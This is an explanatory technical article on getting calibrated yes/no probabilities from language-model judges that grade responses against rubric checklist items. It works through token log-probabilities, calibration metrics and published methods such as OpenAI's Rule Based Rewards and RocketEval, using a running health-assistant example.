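# Getting calibrated probabilities for yes/no rubric questions from language models

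## What a probability for a checklist answer means and how it is scored

Companies that deploy language models write rules for them in plain language and want to know whether the models' responses follow those rules. There are usually too many responses for people to read, so a second language model, called a *judge*, often evaluates them. A whole rule tends to be too loose to judge at once, so it is commonly split into *checklist items*, short yes/no questions that each cover one criterion. The judge's answer to an item is its *verdict*. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, generated 22,985 such items under a few basic requirements, including that a yes must confirm success and that the wording must be concrete.

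A probability indicates how close a yes/no call was, which the verdict alone does not. A developer can use it to accept the sure answers and send the doubtful ones to a person. The probability can be read off the model's output, requested from the model, estimated by counting repeated answers, fitted to labelled examples, or returned by a model trained to do so. These methods often give different numbers for the same item. Choosing between them requires some agreement on what the number is a probability of and how to judge its quality.

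### One rule, one response, one item

Suppose a health assistant has to follow this rule: if a user describes symptoms that could be serious, tell them to get medical care. A user writes that their chest has felt tight on the stairs for two weeks. The assistant replies that this is often muscular, recommends a few days' rest, and adds that if it keeps up, "you may want to have someone take a look at it". One checklist item for the rule is: *Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?*

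The answer could reasonably be yes or no. "Someone" presumably means a doctor, but "may want to" is weak and the advice applies only if the tightness persists. Some set-ups allow a third answer. Furuhashi and colleagues let the judge answer n/a, and the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) can answer CANNOT_ASSESS. A low probability of yes then no longer implies a high probability of no, so the definitions here assume two answers.

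A language model writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose the judge has read the item and the response. For the first token of its verdict, it gives a probability of 0.72 to "Yes", 0.08 to "yes", 0.14 to "No" and 0.02 to "no". The remaining 0.04 is spread over all other tokens, such as the first word of a longer sentence. The 0.72 is the *raw yes probability*. Dividing the total for both spellings of yes (0.80) by the total for all four yes and no tokens (0.96) gives the *normalized yes probability*, which is about 0.83.

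Software usually reports the natural logarithm of a token's probability, called its *log-probability* or logprob. For the token Yes that is ln 0.72, about −0.33; a token with probability 1 would have a logprob of 0. *Log-odds* compare the two answers and are calculated as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of yes. Here yes is five times as probable as no, so the log-odds are ln 5, about 1.6. A probability of 0.50 gives log-odds of 0. Differences between probabilities near 0 or 1 are larger on this scale. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as much as going from 0.50 to 0.91. Corrections for overconfident judges often use log-odds for that reason.

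A probability for a checklist answer can also mean either of two things. The *yes probability*, p, is the estimated probability that the response meets the criterion. The *verdict confidence*, c, is the estimated probability that the verdict is right. If the verdict is yes when p is above 0.5 and no when it is below, c is the larger of p and 1 − p, so responses with p = 0.83 and p = 0.17 both have c = 0.83. Sorting by p is useful for finding violations, and sorting by c is useful for choosing which verdicts a person should recheck. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) use confidence in the second sense in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, a study of yes/no rubric items in student grading. They define it as the chance that the grader's verdict matches the *reference label*, the answer they take as correct when they score the grader.

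### What the number can be a probability of

The judge gave the hedged advice about the stairs a 0.83 probability of yes. If the judge writes its verdict straight away, and the software samples tokens from the unmodified probabilities, then 83% of the runs that end in a yes or a no are guaranteed to end in yes. The number is therefore a perfect forecast of this judge's answers, and would be even if the judge had misread the response. *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper by Wagner and Abend (2026), is about this gap between what a model writes and what is true. A token probability describes words, so using it as the probability of a fact assumes that the two coincide.

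Or the number might estimate how many people would say yes. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports how much physicians differ on items close to the running example. HealthBench, OpenAI's test set of health conversations, includes 60,896 met-or-not-met judgments by physicians on 29,511 cases. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They split on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical and 13.2% where physicians saw no uncertainty. Missing information therefore seems to account for much of the explainable disagreement.

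Despite the large totals, there are few grades per case. 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so the observed share of yes is nearly always 0, one half or 1. Some splits may be lapses that the same physician would not repeat, but no physician graded the same case twice, so this can't be checked. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists reproduced their own earlier reading of atypical samples only 53% of the time.

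Most users have the last reading in mind, which is the probability that the response actually tells the user to see a doctor. Nobody can observe that directly, so a reference label is used instead, often the majority vote of a few raters. A probability that matches the share of raters who say yes can be poorly calibrated against this label. Suppose that 60% of the raters say yes on each of 100 responses, so the majority label is always yes. A judge that gives every response a probability of 0.60 matches the share exactly, but its yes verdicts agree with the label every time, so it is underconfident by 40 points against the label. A judge that always gives 0.99 is almost perfectly calibrated against the label but is 39 points off the share.

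Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed the same thing on real votes. They used ChaosNLI, a set of sentence pairs with 100 human votes per pair on whether one sentence follows from the other, which is a three-way question rather than a compliance item. Its makers chose pairs on which people disagree. An "oracle" that outputs the exact human shares had an expected calibration error of 0.25 against the majority label (defined below; 0 is perfect), while RoBERTa, an ordinary trained text classifier, scored 0.14. Applying temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction, to RoBERTa cut its calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the human shares only from 0.26 to 0.22. (For a yes/no item, that distance is the gap between p and the share of raters who say yes.) Baan and colleagues conclude that where people disagree,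 researchers should compare the model with the human shares rather than the majority label.

Wagner and Abend object that this treats the share of raters as though it were the chance of being right. About a tenth of the American adults in one survey believed the Earth is flat, and a well-informed model should not put the probability at 10%. They also argue that if raters err independently, a 60% share would understate the probability that the majority answer is correct. If each rater is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 raters is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. As they grant, how well this argument applies depends on the domain, since raters who share a misreading don't err independently. Baan, Fernández and colleagues had already separated the two readings themselves in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024). They argue that a model needs to represent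 both and that a single distribution can't, because an even split might mean either that both answers are reasonable or that nobody should trust the prediction.

The objection seems mostly right for compliance items, provided the rule's owner has decided whether wording such as "may want to have someone take a look" counts and has written the decision down. After that, a rater who disagrees is wrong, and the share of raters giving each answer only measures how often people misapply the rule. Until then, there may be no correct answer to calibrate to, and that share is the most defensible target available.

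Even the share of raters who say yes depends on how they were asked. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of collecting ratings. In *forced choice*, a rater must pick yes or no. In *response set* elicitation, the rater marks every answer that is reasonable, which can be both. Suppose that for the advice about the stairs, 40 raters out of 100 accept only yes, 10 accept only no, and 50 would accept either. Under forced choice, the share is 90% if those 50 all pick yes, but it falls to 40% and the majority label flips if they all pick no. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the judge chosen by the usual procedure performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for this effect. A simple fix is to add a Maybe option and tell raters to use it whenever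 both answers are reasonable.

Often no human label exists, and the developer uses a stronger model's verdicts as the reference. The judge's confidence then becomes an estimate of how often it agrees with the stronger model. Suppose the stronger model is wrong on 10 items out of 100, and the judge is wrong on those same 10 and on 5 others. Because each question has only two possible answers, the two models agree whenever both are wrong, so the judge agrees with the reference on 95 items but is right on 85. A confidence of 0.95 would pass the calibration test but be ten points too high. If the errors were independent, the same judge would agree with the reference on only about 78 items and look worse than it is. Shared errors are a real possibility. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language-model judges with models that return probabilities and write no text, and its subtitle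 calls the latter ["Cheaper, Faster, and Wrong in the Same Places"].

### Scoring 100 answers

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of all answers given with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose the judge has answered the doctor item for 100 responses. It gave 80 of its verdicts a confidence of 0.9, and 64 of those match the reference label. It gave the other 20 a confidence of 0.6, and 12 match. Overall, 76 of the 100 verdicts are right.

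*Expected calibration error* (ECE) is computed from bins of answers with similar confidence. It is the average gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by bin size. In the 0.9 bin, accuracy is 64/80 = 0.80, a gap of 0.10. In the 0.6 bin, it is 12/20 = 0.60, so there is no gap. ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At 0.9 confidence, the 64 right answers add 0.01 each and the 16 wrong ones add 0.81 each, for a subtotal of 13.6. At 0.6 confidence, the 12 right answers add 0.16 each and the 8 wrong ones add 0.36 each, for a subtotal of 4.8. The total is 18.4, which divided by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.184. Lower is better for both measures.

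*AUROC* measures ranking only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 76 × 24 = 1,824 such pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 64 × 8 = 512 of them, and 1,120 are ties, so AUROC is (512 + 560) / 1,824, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

If we replaced the judge's confidence with the constant 0.76 and kept its verdicts the same, all the verdicts would fall in one bin with an accuracy of 0.76, so ECE would drop to 0. AUROC would drop to 0.5, because every verdict would have the same confidence. A developer who looked only at ECE would prefer this version, even though its confidence scores can't be used to choose which verdicts to recheck.

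| Confidence attached to the same 100 verdicts | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 80 answers, 0.6 for 20 | 0.08 | 0.184 | 0.59 |
| 0.76 for every answer | 0 | 0.182 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 for 80 answers, 0.6 for 20 | 0 | 0.176 | 0.59 |

The Brier score does not settle the comparison either. It combines a penalty for misstated probabilities with a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones. Here the penalty (0.008) slightly exceeds the reward (0.0064), so the useless constant scores better. Correcting the 0.9 to 0.8 removes the penalty and leaves the reward and the ranking unchanged, as the bottom row shows. Reports should therefore include both calibration and ranking. On rubric items the two can favour different methods, as they did for the larger models on two of the three datasets that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested.

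A well-known way to score well on calibration is to always predict the base rate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten animal pictures, seven of which show cats. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) makes the more general point that, under the calibration measures used before it, always predicting the base rate scores at least as well as honest, informative prediction, and often better.

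ECE has smaller faults too. It depends on where the bin edges fall. If 16 of the 20 answers at 0.6 had been right, two bins would give an ECE of 0.12, but a single bin would give 0.04, because the overconfidence in one group would offset the underconfidence in the other. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) argued that such problems make ECE unfit for comparing calibration methods. ECE also depends on sample size. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) shows with simulated models that the usual estimate is biased, and the bias is worst for well-calibrated models. With 20 answers at a perfectly calibrated 0.6, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.09, larger than the ECE in the worked example.

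A judge can also be calibrated in c and miscalibrated in p. Suppose it gives p = 0.9 to 50 responses, of which 40 meet the criterion, and p = 0.1 to another 50, of which none do. Its confidence is 0.9 on all 100 verdicts and 90 are right, so the ECE of c is 0. But p is too high by 0.10 in both groups (0.9 against an actual rate of 0.8, and 0.1 against 0), so the ECE of p is 0.10. All ten errors are violations that the judge passed as compliant, which the ECE of c doesn't show because it pools the two groups.

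### When most items are met

Physicians marked 77.0% of cases in the HealthBench data as met. A judge that answered yes to every case without reading it would therefore be right 77% of the time, and its F1, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.87. If its confidence were always 0.77, its ECE would be 0. It would still miss every violation. This problem is worse at higher base rates. If 95% of responses comply, a judge that always answers yes with confidence 0.97 has an ECE of 0.02. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can pass for good calibration.

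The AUROC of a judge's confidence can also depend on the base rate. Suppose a judge ignores the response and tosses a coin, reporting 0.9 confidence in each yes and 0.6 in each no. If 77% of items are met, most of its high-confidence yeses are right and most of its low-confidence noes are wrong, so the AUROC of its confidence is 0.77. If half are met, it is 0.5. Ranking the responses by p and comparing that ranking with met and not met gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, which shows that the judge is guessing.

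In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend scoring the verdicts themselves by averaging the accuracy on met items and the accuracy on unmet items. The judge that always answers yes gets 50%. Balanced accuracy is a rescaling of Youden's J, which is the sum of those two accuracies minus 1. If the two accuracies are the same for both systems being compared, the measured difference between the systems is the true difference multiplied by J. Suppose a judge recognizes 90% of met items and 60% of unmet ones, so J is 0.5. If one assistant meets the doctor item in 80% of its responses and another in 60%, the judge will report 80% and 70%, a difference of 10 points instead of 20.

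The same judge shows why a probability calibrated on one set of answers can be wrong on another. On a checklist where 77% of items are met, its yes verdicts are right 88% of the time, so a confidence of 0.88 would be correct. If it grades an assistant that meets only 30% of the items, and is just as good at telling met items from unmet ones, its yes verdicts are right 49% of the time.

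## The case for reading the probability of the word yes

A judge computes a probability for yes before it writes anything, but its written verdict leaves that number out. It will usually write the same word whether the probability is 0.55 or 0.99. The simplest way to get a probability for a checklist item is therefore to read the probability of yes at the *verdict token*, the place in the output where the judge writes yes or no. This takes a single pass through the model and requires no labelled examples or further training.

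Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, call the written verdict a "one-bit degradation" of the token probabilities and measured how much information the verdict loses. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved maths problems from GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Each model then judged whether its own solutions were correct. The table shows how well two scores from the same judge rank correct solutions above wrong ones.

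| Judge and test set | AUROC of the written verdict | AUROC of the normalized yes probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 |

For a score with only two values, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so Llama's verdicts on MATH were barely better than chance. Its probabilities still ranked a correct solution above a wrong one about 70% of the time. This can happen when a judge answers yes to almost everything but gives yes a slightly lower probability for wrong solutions. If correct solutions get about 0.97 and wrong ones about 0.90, every verdict is yes, but a cutoff of 0.95 would separate the two groups.

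A continuous score also lets a developer decide how much to review. Suppose the developer has time to check 66 of the 1,319 GSM8K answers, or 5%. The 66 answers with the lowest yes probability from Gemma 3 included about 21 of its 80 wrong solutions, whereas 66 answers picked at random would include about 4. Written verdicts only sort the answers into two groups, whose sizes the developer can't control.

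These were maths answers with known solutions rather than rubric items. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration figures, because choosing which answers to review depends only on their order. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and a classifier trained on the judge's internal activations caught more errors with the same 5% review budget. The result therefore supports the yes probability as a better way to rank answers than the verdict, but it doesn't show whether yes is correct 90% of the time when its probability is 0.9.

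Reading the token's probability also avoids sampling noise. If a judge has a 0.60 chance of writing yes, a developer who estimates that chance by running the judge repeatedly needs about 370 runs to get within five percentage points 95% of the time. The token probabilities give the figure in one run, as long as the judge writes its verdict straight away.

### From the prompt to the number

Suppose a smaller judge evaluates the advice about chest tightness on the stairs against the item *Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?* The prompt contains the item, the conversation and an instruction to answer only Yes or No. It ends where the judge's answer begins, so the next token should be the verdict. The developer requests one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates, then exponentiates each log-probability to get a probability.

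Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.50 to "Yes", 0.04 to "yes", 0.34 to "No", 0.02 to "no", and the remaining 0.10 to all other tokens. The raw yes probability is that of "Yes" alone, 0.50. Adding the probability of "yes" gives the *pooled yes probability*, 0.54. Dividing that by the total for all yes and no tokens gives the normalized yes probability, 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60.

With a cutoff of 0.5, the raw figure is a tie and the normalized one is a moderately clear yes. The raw figure also depends on how the model spells its answer, which has nothing to do with the response being judged. If a change in the prompt's layout moved 0.20 from "Yes" to "yes", the raw yes probability would fall to 0.30 and the other two would stay the same, so raw figures are a poor basis for comparing two judges or two versions of a prompt.

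With one token for each answer, normalizing reduces to a familiar function. Let a be the log-probability of Yes and b the log-probability of No. Then

p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

which is the logistic function applied to the difference a − b. In the example, a is ln 0.50 = −0.69 and b is ln 0.34 = −1.08. The difference is 0.39, and the logistic function turns it into 0.595, the same as 0.50 / 0.84. The difference a − b is thus the log-odds of the normalized probability. With several spellings the same identity holds if the logarithms of the two pooled totals replace a and b: ln(0.54 / 0.36) is 0.41, which gives 0.60.

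A developer who runs the model directly can therefore skip the softmax. Softmax divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels, so the difference between the model's scores for Yes and No gives the same answer. The result depends on the sampling temperature if the software applies temperature before it reports probabilities. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the difference from 0.39 to 0.77 and moves p from 0.60 to 0.68. The order of the responses stays the same, but anyone who reads p as a probability, or applies a fixed cutoff, needs to know whether the software applied temperature first.

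Pooling requires a list of spellings, and a loose matching rule can include unrelated words. Gulati and Wunder found that 765 tokens in Gemma 3's vocabulary begin with "no" once case and spaces are ignored, among them " not" and " November". They computed the score with this loose rule and again with exact matches only. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0011, presumably because words like "November" have almost no probability at that position. The risk could be greater on a checklist, where a judge may put substantial probability on "Not" as the start of "Not applicable", and the loose rule would count it as a no.

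### What the discarded probability can mean

Normalizing effectively splits the 0.10 of probability that went to other tokens between "yes" and "no" in the same 60:40 ratio as the rest. Whether that is reasonable depends on what those tokens were.

Some may open a longer sentence, such as "The response suggests ...", which would still end in a verdict. If the remaining 0.10 consists entirely of such openings, the judge's overall chance of concluding yes lies between 0.54 (none of them lead to yes) and 0.64 (all of them do). The normalized figure of 0.60 is a guess within that range. If the spellings of yes had only 0.24 and those of no 0.16, the normalized figure would still be 0.60, but the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.84. The total for yes and no is therefore worth saving next to p. A low total usually means that the prompt failed to get the judge to answer in the expected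 form.

Tokens other than yes and no may also be answers. A judge that begins "Partly" is giving an answer between yes and no, which would be a sensible reading of "you may want to have someone take a look at it". Normalizing over yes and no hides that answer, just as forced choice hides when human raters would accept both options in the work of Guerdan and colleagues. If the rule's owner considers a hedged recommendation insufficient, it is better to state that in the item than to rely on the ratio.

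The question may also not apply. Someone who asks the health assistant how many calories a banana contains has described no symptoms, so the rule about serious symptoms doesn't apply to the reply. The literal answer to *Does the response tell the user to see a doctor?* is still no, but the reply hasn't broken the rule. A question such as *Is the recommendation to see a doctor clear?* doesn't even have a sensible literal answer.

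In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used Llama3-70B-Instruct to score conversations against a pool of 100 safety rules. They first asked it for a score between 0 and 1, but in most cases it returned 0, 0.5 or 1, which made the rules hard to tell apart. They then asked it whether the response followed the rule and normalized the scores for Yes and No. This gave finer gradations, but the probabilities fluctuated when the rule was irrelevant to the conversation, such as when the model applied a rule about animal protection to a discussion of cybercrime.

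This kind of noise was especially harmful to Li and colleagues' method. For each pair of responses, they looked for the five rules on which the two scores differed most, with some preference for rules close to the topic of the prompt. An irrelevant rule with noisy scores can easily show a large difference by chance and displace a rule that matters.

The prompt adds a third option, "Irrelevant", for conversations the rule does not concern. "Yes" means the conversation follows the rule and "No" means it does not, and the judge must return only one of the three words. When the rule is irrelevant, most of the probability can go to the third word, so P(Yes) and P(No) are both small. The score is P(Yes) − P(No), which ranges from −1 to 1 and is close to 0 when the rule doesn't apply.

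Li and colleagues describe the new scores as more robust, but they give no measurements with and without the option. One of their examples suggests that the option did not remove all the noise. The two responses in it were lists of topics for short videos about pets. One of the five rules selected was about supporting privacy-preserving practices, and the two lists' scores on it differed by 0.53, which seems hard to justify for lists of pet topics.

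P(Yes) − P(No) works for comparing two responses, but it isn't a probability and should not be reported as one. The score is close to 0 both when Yes and No are evenly split and when the rule is almost certainly irrelevant. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, because the result is P(Yes) plus half of P(Irrelevant), which counts an irrelevant rule as half met. For compliance work, two separate numbers are more informative: the probability that the rule applies, 1 − P(Irrelevant), and the probability of yes given that it applies, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). If Yes has 0.06, No 0.04 and Irrelevant 0.90, the second number is 0.60, as in the running example, but the first is only 0.10, so the developer should not rely on the 0.60.

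### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

The best-documented use of yes/no token probabilities to enforce a written policy comes from OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted to train a chat model to follow detailed rules about unsafe requests without collecting large numbers of human ratings. They had noticed that language models classify more accurately when given one specific question, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when asked to rate a response against a whole policy.

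The policy had two parts. A content policy sorted requests into categories within four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A behaviour policy then assigned one of three kinds of response to each category. A *hard refusal* is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A *soft refusal*, for example to someone who expresses a wish to self-harm, declines but acknowledges the person's emotional state and encourages them to seek help. For everything else, including requests to classify or summarize harmful text, the model should *comply*.

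Mu and colleagues broke these descriptions down into 21 *propositions*, checklist items phrased as statements, such as that the response contains a short apology, uses judgmental language, or gives disallowed content. The same proposition can count for or against a response. For example, encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesired in a hard one.

For each proposition, Mu and colleagues gave a grader model a prompt with the relevant parts of the policy, some worked examples and an instruction to output only the token yes or no. They used the probabilities of those two tokens to estimate the probability that the proposition was true. They chose a grader trained to be helpful but without safety training, because it labelled disallowed content with higher precision.

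They combined the estimates in two stages. The first stage grouped propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable apart from style, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content. They calculated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of its propositions, then dividing by the total over all classes. In a simplified example, suppose the grader gives a refusal 0.9 for containing an apology, 0.8 for stating that the model can't comply and 0.1 for being judgmental, which leaves 0.9 for not being judgmental. The product for an ideal refusal is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.65. If the only other class is "judgmental", with 0.10, the probability of ideal is 0.65 / 0.75, or about 0.87.

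Multiplying the probabilities treats the propositions as independent, but they often are not. For example, apologies and refusals tend to appear together. Multiplying also magnifies small differences between the raw and normalized probabilities of the token. If three items each have a normalized probability of 0.60, the product is 0.22, but if their raw probabilities are 0.50, it is 0.13.

In the second stage, the proposition probabilities and the five class probabilities became inputs to a linear formula. The total reward for a response is

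R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + ... + w_Nφ_N,

where R_helpful is the score from an existing model of helpfulness, each φ is one of the probabilities and each w is a fitted weight. There were 20 such inputs for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance. To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of different quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For each pair in which one response should rank above the other, the penalty was

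max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)),

which is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. With so few weights, the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

This design can tolerate some errors in the probabilities. If the grader's probability for "contains an apology" is 0.2 too high on every response, the excess cancels when the formula compares two responses. If the probabilities fall in too narrow a range, a larger weight can compensate. The direct inputs only have to be informative about the responses, although the multiplied class probabilities are more sensitive to such errors.

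The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand to check the graders. The table shows how accuracy rose with grader size. The Large model was comparable in size to GPT-4, and the others used about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its training compute. The last two rows give the share of comparisons in which the total reward ranked a flawed response above the ideal one.

| | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large |
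|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| Accuracy on "encourages professional help" | 56.9% | 44.2% | 72.8% | 92.4% |
| Ranking errors, hard refusals | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Ranking errors, requests to comply with | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

"Encourages professional help" is nearly the same as the doctor item in the running example. A softer item, "gently encourages the user to seek help", is closer to the assistant's wording, and the Large grader was right on it 87.9% of the time. The grader's accuracy across items ranged from 82.9% on whether the response fully complies to 99.6% on threatening language.

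The smaller graders' accuracy varied widely between propositions. XSmall was right about insulting language only 2.0% of the time. On additional content in a refusal, XSmall was right 91.7% of the time and Small only 8.2%. A grader that gave nearly the same answer to every response would produce this pattern, because its accuracy would depend almost entirely on how many responses have the trait. Averages over propositions can hide such failures, so developers should check accuracy on each proposition separately.

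The 93.6% is probably somewhat too high, since Mu and colleagues adjusted the grading prompts by hand on the same 518 responses. The ranking errors have a similar weakness, because the researchers had used the propositions, along with other automatic filters, to confirm that the generated responses had the intended flaws. Low error rates therefore partly reflect the graders' consistency with their own earlier judgments.

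None of these figures measures calibration, and the researchers may not have assumed it. When they later needed yes/no labels to evaluate the trained models, they used the hand-labelled set to choose a cutoff for each proposition, although a cutoff of 0.5 gives the highest expected accuracy when probabilities are calibrated.

The chat model trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on a combined measure of avoiding unsafe content and avoiding needless refusals, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety ratings. But Mu and colleagues did not train a version that used the graders' written verdicts instead of their probabilities, so the result can't show how much the continuous scores contributed.

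### RocketEval and small judges

The one-bit objection matters most for small judges, which are cheap to run but often split almost evenly between yes and no. *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gave models of several sizes the checklist questions from WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 real user queries, and sampled each answer several times. With three samples per question, Qwen2-1.5B gave both answers to more than half of the questions, so a single written verdict from such a judge is largely luck. If its yes probability were the same on every question, it would have to lie between about 0.21 and 0.79 to produce that much disagreement.

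Having the small judge think first did not help. Wei and colleagues had models score responses from 1 to 10 and checked how often the resulting comparisons matched those of GPT-4o. Qwen2-1.5B agreed with GPT-4o 40.1% of the time when it scored directly and 36.4% when it wrote its own analysis first. When it received GPT-4o's analysis instead, agreement rose to 70.3%. Some of that increase is because the analysis and the reference scores both came from GPT-4o. But agreement with a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also rose, from 40.6% to 58.2%, so the small model seems able to use a good analysis that it can't produce itself.

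They also found that earlier answers affect later ones. When they put the questions to a judge in one continuous conversation and set its previous answers to all "Yes" or all "No", its answer to the current question often changed with them. The effect grew with the number of previous questions and tended to be larger in smaller models.

RocketEval's design follows from these findings. GPT-4o writes one set of five to ten yes/no questions for each query. A small judge then answers every question separately for each response, so that no answer can influence another. The method combines the normalized yes probabilities using either a plain average or a predictor fitted to human annotations.

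Reading the probability of yes avoids the sampling noise of written verdicts and preserves the judge's uncertainty. Suppose a response has eight items and the judge gives each a yes probability of 0.60. The share of yes verdicts in one sampled run would have a standard deviation of 0.17, so scores of 0.50 and 0.75 would both be unremarkable. The average of the eight probabilities is 0.60 every time. If the judge always wrote its more probable answer, the noise would disappear, but the response would score 1.0, the same as one with eight items at 0.99.

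With the small model Gemma-2-2B as the judge, RocketEval ranked the tested models in nearly the same order as human preferences did (a Spearman correlation of 0.965), at about 2% of the cost of using GPT-4o in large-scale evaluations. A ranking averages over many items, so random errors on single items largely cancel, and a bias towards yes that affects all models equally doesn't change the order. Judging whether one particular reply broke one particular rule involves no such averaging, so the correlation gives little indication of how far to trust a single probability of 0.60.

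### Getting hold of the token probabilities

This method assumes that the first token is the verdict. But a judge may begin with a line break, a quotation mark, bold formatting symbols or the opening bracket of a structured answer. The probabilities at that position are then mostly for layout tokens, and yes and no may be missing from the list. Instructing the judge to return only one word, as in the prompts of Li and colleagues, usually reduces the problem. Where the interface allows it, the developer can also write the beginning of the judge's answer, for example "Verdict:", so that the next token has to be the answer. Otherwise the software must find where yes or no appears in the judge's output and read the probabilities there. Those probabilities depend on everything the judge has written before that position, including any reasoning.

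Mistakes in this step are easy to miss because the calculation still returns a plausible number. Gulati and Wunder recomputed every yes probability and compared it with the one stored when the judge first ran. By doing this, they found an outdated file of token probabilities that all their automatic version checks had missed.

Commercial interfaces also return only the most probable tokens, typically the top 20, according to Gulati and Wunder. They simulated this cap on their three open models by discarding everything below the top 20 and normalizing over the remaining spellings of the two answers. If no spelling of either answer remained, they set p to 0.5. The largest change in AUROC was 0.00009. They used the fallback for at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any of the six settings, and never used it in four of them.

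So 20 candidates seem to be enough for ranking, at least when the prompt reliably produces a yes or a no, but the cap can still distort individual probabilities. If a judge gives Yes a probability of 0.9995 and No falls outside the top 20, the normalized probability of yes becomes exactly 1 and its log-odds become infinite, which breaks any later correction that uses log-odds. A simple repair is to give the missing No the probability of the 20th candidate, for example 0.00001. A missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list, so this gives a lower limit on the log-odds if only one spelling of no is in use.

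An interface that returns only the chosen token's probability is much more restrictive. In the running example, it would return only the 0.50 for "Yes". The remaining 0.50 could be nearly all "No" or nearly all "yes", so the developer could neither pool nor normalize.

One reason to prefer a judge with open weights is that whoever runs the model can read the probability of every token. With a hosted model, access to these probabilities depends on the provider and sometimes on the model or setting, and the provider can change it. A developer should check in the current documentation that the exact model returns log-probabilities, and how many, before building a compliance pipeline on them. If the interface returns only text, any probability has to come from what the judge writes.

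## The case for asking the model to state a number

A developer can also ask the judge to write a probability in its output. This number is the judge's *stated confidence*, which many papers call verbalized confidence. The method works through any interface that returns text. Some researchers would ask for the number even if they could read the token probabilities, because they think the two measure different things.

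### Predicting an answer and reporting its probability

Wagner and Abend make the argument with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If a user asks a model to predict a toss, the model does best by always answering heads, which is right 60% of the time. If it answered heads in only 60% of its runs, it would be right 52% of the time. A good predictor should therefore give the word "heads" a probability close to 1, although the chance of heads is 0.6. If the user asks for the probability of heads instead, the accurate answer is 60%. They call this *second-order prediction*.

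The same applies to a checklist item. A judge might estimate a 0.6 probability that "you may want to have someone take a look at it" counts as telling the user to see a doctor. Training that rewards correct answers still pushes the judge to write yes every time, which moves the yes probability towards 1. On this view, token probabilities that exceed accuracy are not a calibration failure, and Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to expect the two to match.

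The argument is weaker for yes/no items than it looks. Giving yes a probability of 0.60 lowers a judge's accuracy only if the software samples the verdict. If the software always takes the more probable word, the judge answers yes every time. The argument also concerns how developers usually train these models, rather than tokens as such. Wagner and Abend make an exception for estimators trained for the purpose, and a judge trained on labelled items to predict the label could well give calibrated yes probabilities.

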